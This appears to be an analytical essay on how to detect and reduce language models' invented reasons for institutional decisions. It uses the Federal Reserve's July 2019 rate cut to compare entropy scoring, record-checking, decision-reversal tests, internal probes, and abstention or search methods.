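*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores each claim by sorting 25 new answers into those that support, contradict or ignore it, then calculating the entropy of the three groups. Suppose one answer attributes a decision to Trump, and 25 new answers give economic reasons without mentioning him. Since a decision can have several causes, these answers don't contradict the claim, so all 25 go in the "ignore" group. The entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 had attributed the decision to Trump. For claims about reasons,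 a better score would be the number of new answers that support the claim.

Even a perfect measure of a model's uncertainty would not test whether its explanation is sound, because a model can be statistically confident in an invalid explanation. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* makes this point about entropy methods in general.

### Look for the reason in the record

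Checking the record is slower, but it tests whether there is evidence for a reason. A checker splits the answer into claims and picks out the reasons. For each reason, the checker finds the passage that comes closest to supporting it and decides whether that passage supports, contradicts or doesn't mention it. The checker also notes who gave the reason, when, and for which decision. This table applies the method to five possible answers about July 2019.

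| Reason in a model's answer | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The Fed said it was responding to global developments and muted inflation." | The announcement gives both reasons. | Supported |
| "The Fed cut because the job market had weakened." | The announcement describes the labor market as strong. | Contradicted |
| "The Fed cut because the neutral interest rate had fallen." | Clarida made this argument in the transcript. | Supported as Clarida's argument, but not as the committee's reason |
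| "The Fed cut because of pressure from Trump." | The announcement doesn't mention Trump. | Not mentioned |
| "The Fed cut to counter tightening financial conditions." | Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, argued for this in March 2020, according to Axios. | A real reason for a different decision |

The speaker's role matters because not everyone who takes part in a meeting has a vote. The minutes attribute their three reasons to "participants who favored a reduction", in a passage reproduced in *FOMC Minutes* (Calculated Risk, 2019). Seven regional bank presidents took part without a vote, so the minutes don't establish that all eight members who voted for the cut shared these reasons. Some participants wanted a larger cut and others wanted none, as Crutsinger (2019) reported in *Notes from Fed's July meeting show officials widely divided on rate cut*.

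Official wording can also cover more than one aim. Mary Daly, a non-voting president, told the meeting that the committee was trying "to accomplish, with one set of language, two different kinds of things". It was responding to risks in the incoming data and also trying to raise inflation after years of missing its target. A model that repeated the announcement would be right about the stated reason but would not reveal the tension between these two aims.

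The result of a check can change as new documents come out. A checker with only the announcement would have found no support for the neutral-rate argument, but the transcript later provided it. "Not mentioned" therefore means the checker has found no evidence so far. Even the transcript doesn't establish everyone's motives, since the speakers knew the public would eventually read it.

Transcripts of other meetings don't show whether Trump influenced the Fed's vote in July 2019. Schneider and Derby reported that policymakers said almost nothing about Trump's attacks in the transcripts of the Fed's eight meetings in 2018. That is modest evidence about 2018, when the Fed was raising rates, but officials might avoid mentioning a president in a recorded meeting even if they were worried about him.

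Language models can do much of this work, including finding passages and suggesting labels. But Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that automated judges share the failures they are supposed to detect, and recommend that an expert confirm the labels for high-risk claims. They expect that a checker may accept a passage that is merely on the right topic, reject a reasonable inference, or miss a source that nobody added to its collection.

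"The Fed cut because of the trade war" would be hard to label, because a lenient checker might count it as supported while a strict one might reject it. The minutes linked the cut to slower growth overseas, and described that slowdown as "perhaps related in part" to international trade. The best label is partial support, because the answer presented a possible contributing factor as the cause.

There seems to be no published figure for how accurately automated checkers judge institutions' reasons. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because in Valjakka and colleagues' test on general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged almost half of one model's answers.

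Even a much better checker would raise many false alarms if invented reasons were rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reasons are invented, and a checker flags 90% of those but also 10% of the others. It would flag 45 invented reasons and 95 sound ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be wrong. It could still save time, since a person would review 140 reasons instead of 1,000, but it should not delete reasons automatically.

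### Reverse the decision

Wang proposes testing whether a model's explanations still hold when researchers withhold the outcome of a decision, swap it or change it. His proposal is about individuals' choices, but researchers could adapt it to the Fed in three ways:

- **Withhold the decision.** Give the model only the economic data available before the vote, and ask what the committee will do and why.
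- **Reverse the decision.** In a new conversation, tell the model that the committee left the rate unchanged, and ask why.
- **Swap the reasons.** Offer the model the reasons for the March 2020 cut, and ask whether they explain the cut of July 2019.

If a model explains imaginary decisions as confidently as real ones, its confidence is poor evidence that it knows the reason. For example, if it confidently explains 19 of 20 real decisions and 18 of 20 imaginary ones made by reversing them, a confident explanation is only 19/18, or about 1.06, times as likely for a real decision as for an imaginary one. If it confidently explained only two of the reversed decisions, the ratio would be 9.5.

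The July 2019 cut is too well known to be a good test of this kind. A model might remember the cut and correct the question, which would show that it knew the outcome but not whether it knew the reason. Obscure decisions, or descriptions without names and dates, would work better.

A model that can argue for both outcomes isn't necessarily making a mistake. Two of the ten voters preferred to leave the rate unchanged, and Daly, who supported the cut, acknowledged that the latest data alone might justify a decision to "stand pat and wait for more data". The mistake would be to present either argument as the committee's known reason. Researchers should also look for reasons that fit both outcomes. Uncertainty about trade could justify a cut as insurance or a delay until the uncertainty cleared, so by itself it doesn't explain why the committee chose to cut.

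Reversing the decision can still miss an invented reason. Trump wanted lower rates, so pressure from him could explain a cut but not a decision to leave the rate unchanged. A model that attributed the cut to his pressure, and gave no political reason when told the rate was left unchanged, would seem to pass the test even if that pressure had no effect. The test therefore measures how readily a model rationalizes, but it can't establish that a particular reason is true.

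Wang accepts that for decisions known only from archives, a model's account may often remain a hypothesis. To test it, researchers need evidence that would differ if the hypothesis were true. For example, they could compare how the Fed responded to similar economic conditions before and after Trump's attacks began, though there may be too few similar decisions to give a clear answer.

### Look for signals inside the model

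Developers can also look at a model's internal activity. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 11 fairly small models in *The Confidence Manifold*. They trained *probes*, simple programs that learn to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activity inside a model as it processes each answer.

Probes did well on questions about popular misconceptions, where repeated sampling is weakest. In a comparison on four of the models, semantic entropy scored between 0.55 and 0.60, and the probes between 0.80 and 0.94. The signal also seems to affect what models write. When Cho and colleagues strengthened or weakened it in one model, the error rate varied between 52% and 61%. But on more ordinary questions, probes did little better than a measure of the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true.

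A probe trained on one kind of question often fails on another. Probes trained only on misconceptions scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on questions about science, common sense and fact-checking. Training on several sets of questions together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for five models tuned to follow instructions. On another set, with a different format, the misconception probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, which is worse than guessing. A new probe trained on that set scored 0.99, so the models did contain a usable signal, but not where the old probes measured it.

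None of these questions were about why an institution made a decision, so it is unclear whether a probe would transfer to reasons. Training one on reasons would be difficult because somebody would have to label thousands of motives as true or false. It is encouraging that Cho and colleagues needed only 25 labeled examples to get most of the benefit in one very small model, but their examples had known answers.

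These probes can also miss an invented reason that happens to be true, because they learn to separate true answers from false ones. A signal for whether the model has any evidence for its reason would be more useful. The internal features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones come closer to this, but a model can recognize the Federal Reserve without having evidence about why the Fed cut its rate.

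Ordinary users can't run a probe on most commercial chatbots because the companies don't give them access to the model's internal activity. Cho and colleagues tested the method on answers supplied by researchers, and left open whether it works on text that a model writes freely.

### What would a good answer contain?

A good answer to a "why" question separates the stated reason from what others have inferred. For the Fed's cut, the answer could have five parts.

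| Part of the answer | Example |
|---|---|
| What the institution decided | On 31 July 2019 the Fed cut its target range by a quarter of a point, by 8 votes to 2. |
| The stated reason | Its announcement cited global developments and muted inflation. |
| What the record adds | The minutes also cite risk management. In the transcript, Richard Clarida argued that the neutral interest rate had fallen. |
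| Outside interpretations | BNN Bloomberg described the cut as insurance for growth and inflation. |
| What remains unknown | The announcement doesn't mention Trump's attacks on the Fed, which leaves open whether they influenced any vote. |

Most people want a shorter answer. "The Fed said it cut its rate because of global developments and muted inflation" is accurate in one sentence, as long as the model keeps the words "the Fed said". When no reason is on record, the model can answer, "The committee voted to close the library, and I found no recorded reason." It could add that councils often close libraries to save money, as long as it makes clear that it has no evidence about this one.

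Some questions need a correction as well as an answer. If a user asks why the Fed gave in to Trump in July 2019, the model should point out that nobody has established that it did, then give the Fed's stated reasons for cutting rates. Under Taranukhin and Shwartz's scoring scheme, a model can answer, narrow the claim, ask for missing facts, warn the user, correct a false assumption or decline to answer, and one response can do several of these.

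They also propose scoring a high-risk response zero for its handling of uncertainty if it presents an unsupported deadline or similar claim as settled law. A similar rule would suit invented motives, because an answer with the right date, vote and interest rate could otherwise earn most of the marks while misleading the reader about the reason for the decision.

### Do instructions, training and search help?

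Giving a model permission to say "I don't know" helps, though perhaps less than the main result suggests. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* tested two small models on factual questions, using many wordings and settings for each. Of the questions the models got wrong, 36% produced confident errors under every wording. With the added instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the share in which a model expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

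However, a question counted as "uncertain" if the model never answered correctly and expressed uncertainty at least once, so a user who asked only once might still have received a confident error. The instruction also made little difference to mistakes that some other wording could correct. These made up more than 60% of the total with or without the instruction. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the few persistent errors that remained.

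Training could make models abstain more reliably. Rewarding models for saying "I don't know" reduces wrong answers to questions that a program can check, but it seems that no one has published a test of training a model to abstain when an institution's reasons aren't on record. Such training would need to include decisions with published reasons as well as decisions without them. If the right answer to every training question about a committee were "I don't know", the model might refuse to explain the Fed's cut even when given the announcement.

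Search is the obvious remedy when the reasons are public. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, only methods that gave a model outside information corrected a meaningful share of persistent errors, about 20% of those they flagged. The researchers suggest that the information has to include the specific fact the model is missing. A search tool could supply that fact for the Fed's cut by retrieving the announcement, but it would find no such document for a library closure with no recorded reason.

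Developers could also tell a model to label each reason as recorded or inferred. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether this reduces invented motives in answers about institutions, and the model might label an invented reason as recorded. Asking it for the exact passage would make that mistake easier to catch, but a person or program would still have to check the passage against the original, since models sometimes alter quotations. If the instructions are so strict that the model challenges every assumption, it may also reject true ones.

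Anyone testing such an instruction should count both the invented reasons that the model presents as known and the recorded reasons that it omits or marks as guesses. If an instruction halved the invented reasons but hid a third of the recorded ones, the loss would outweigh the gain for most users.

### Would cautious answers protect institutions from scrutiny?

A chatbot that repeated only official reasons would help officials who lie. In 2018, it would have said that Wilbur Ross wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. A ministry could publish a respectable reason for an embarrassing decision and rely on chatbots to repeat it. Institutions with the most control over their own records would benefit most.

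This is a serious objection to a rule that allows only official reasons, but invented reasons don't provide much scrutiny either. A chatbot that invents a need to save money may protect a council that had a worse motive. Readers who learn that a chatbot makes up motives may also dismiss a well-supported accusation.

Models should therefore discuss inferred motives, label them as inferences and give the evidence. A good answer about the census today would give Ross's stated reason, the Supreme Court's doubts about it and the evidence of an interest in apportionment, and would say that the Court did not identify his real reason. This answer is much less favorable to Ross than his own account, and a reader can check every part of it.

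A harder question is how much evidence a model needs before it mentions a motive. The kinds of evidence the Supreme Court listed in *Arlington Heights*, such as departures from normal procedure, are a reasonable starting point. A message to Ross about apportionment is stronger evidence than the fact that his party stood to benefit. In the Fed's case, Trump's attacks came before the cut, but the order of events alone is weak evidence. A model could reasonably say the link is unproven if a user asked about it, and otherwise leave it out of a one-sentence answer.

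Labels can also be abused to spread a baseless accusation, as in "Some people believe the chair took a bribe," which both attributes and hedges the claim. The model should say who made the accusation and what evidence they gave, and leave the accusation out if it can find neither. This will sometimes keep a true suspicion out of an answer until someone finds evidence for it.

Models can help people look for that evidence. Wang argues that a language model can deserve credit for suggesting a hypothesis worth testing, even when it can't explain a decision. A reporter could ask a model for possible reasons a council closed a library, along with the documents that would support or undermine each one. The model might suggest budget papers, a building survey, visitor counts and correspondence with potential buyers of the site, which the reporter could then request from the council.
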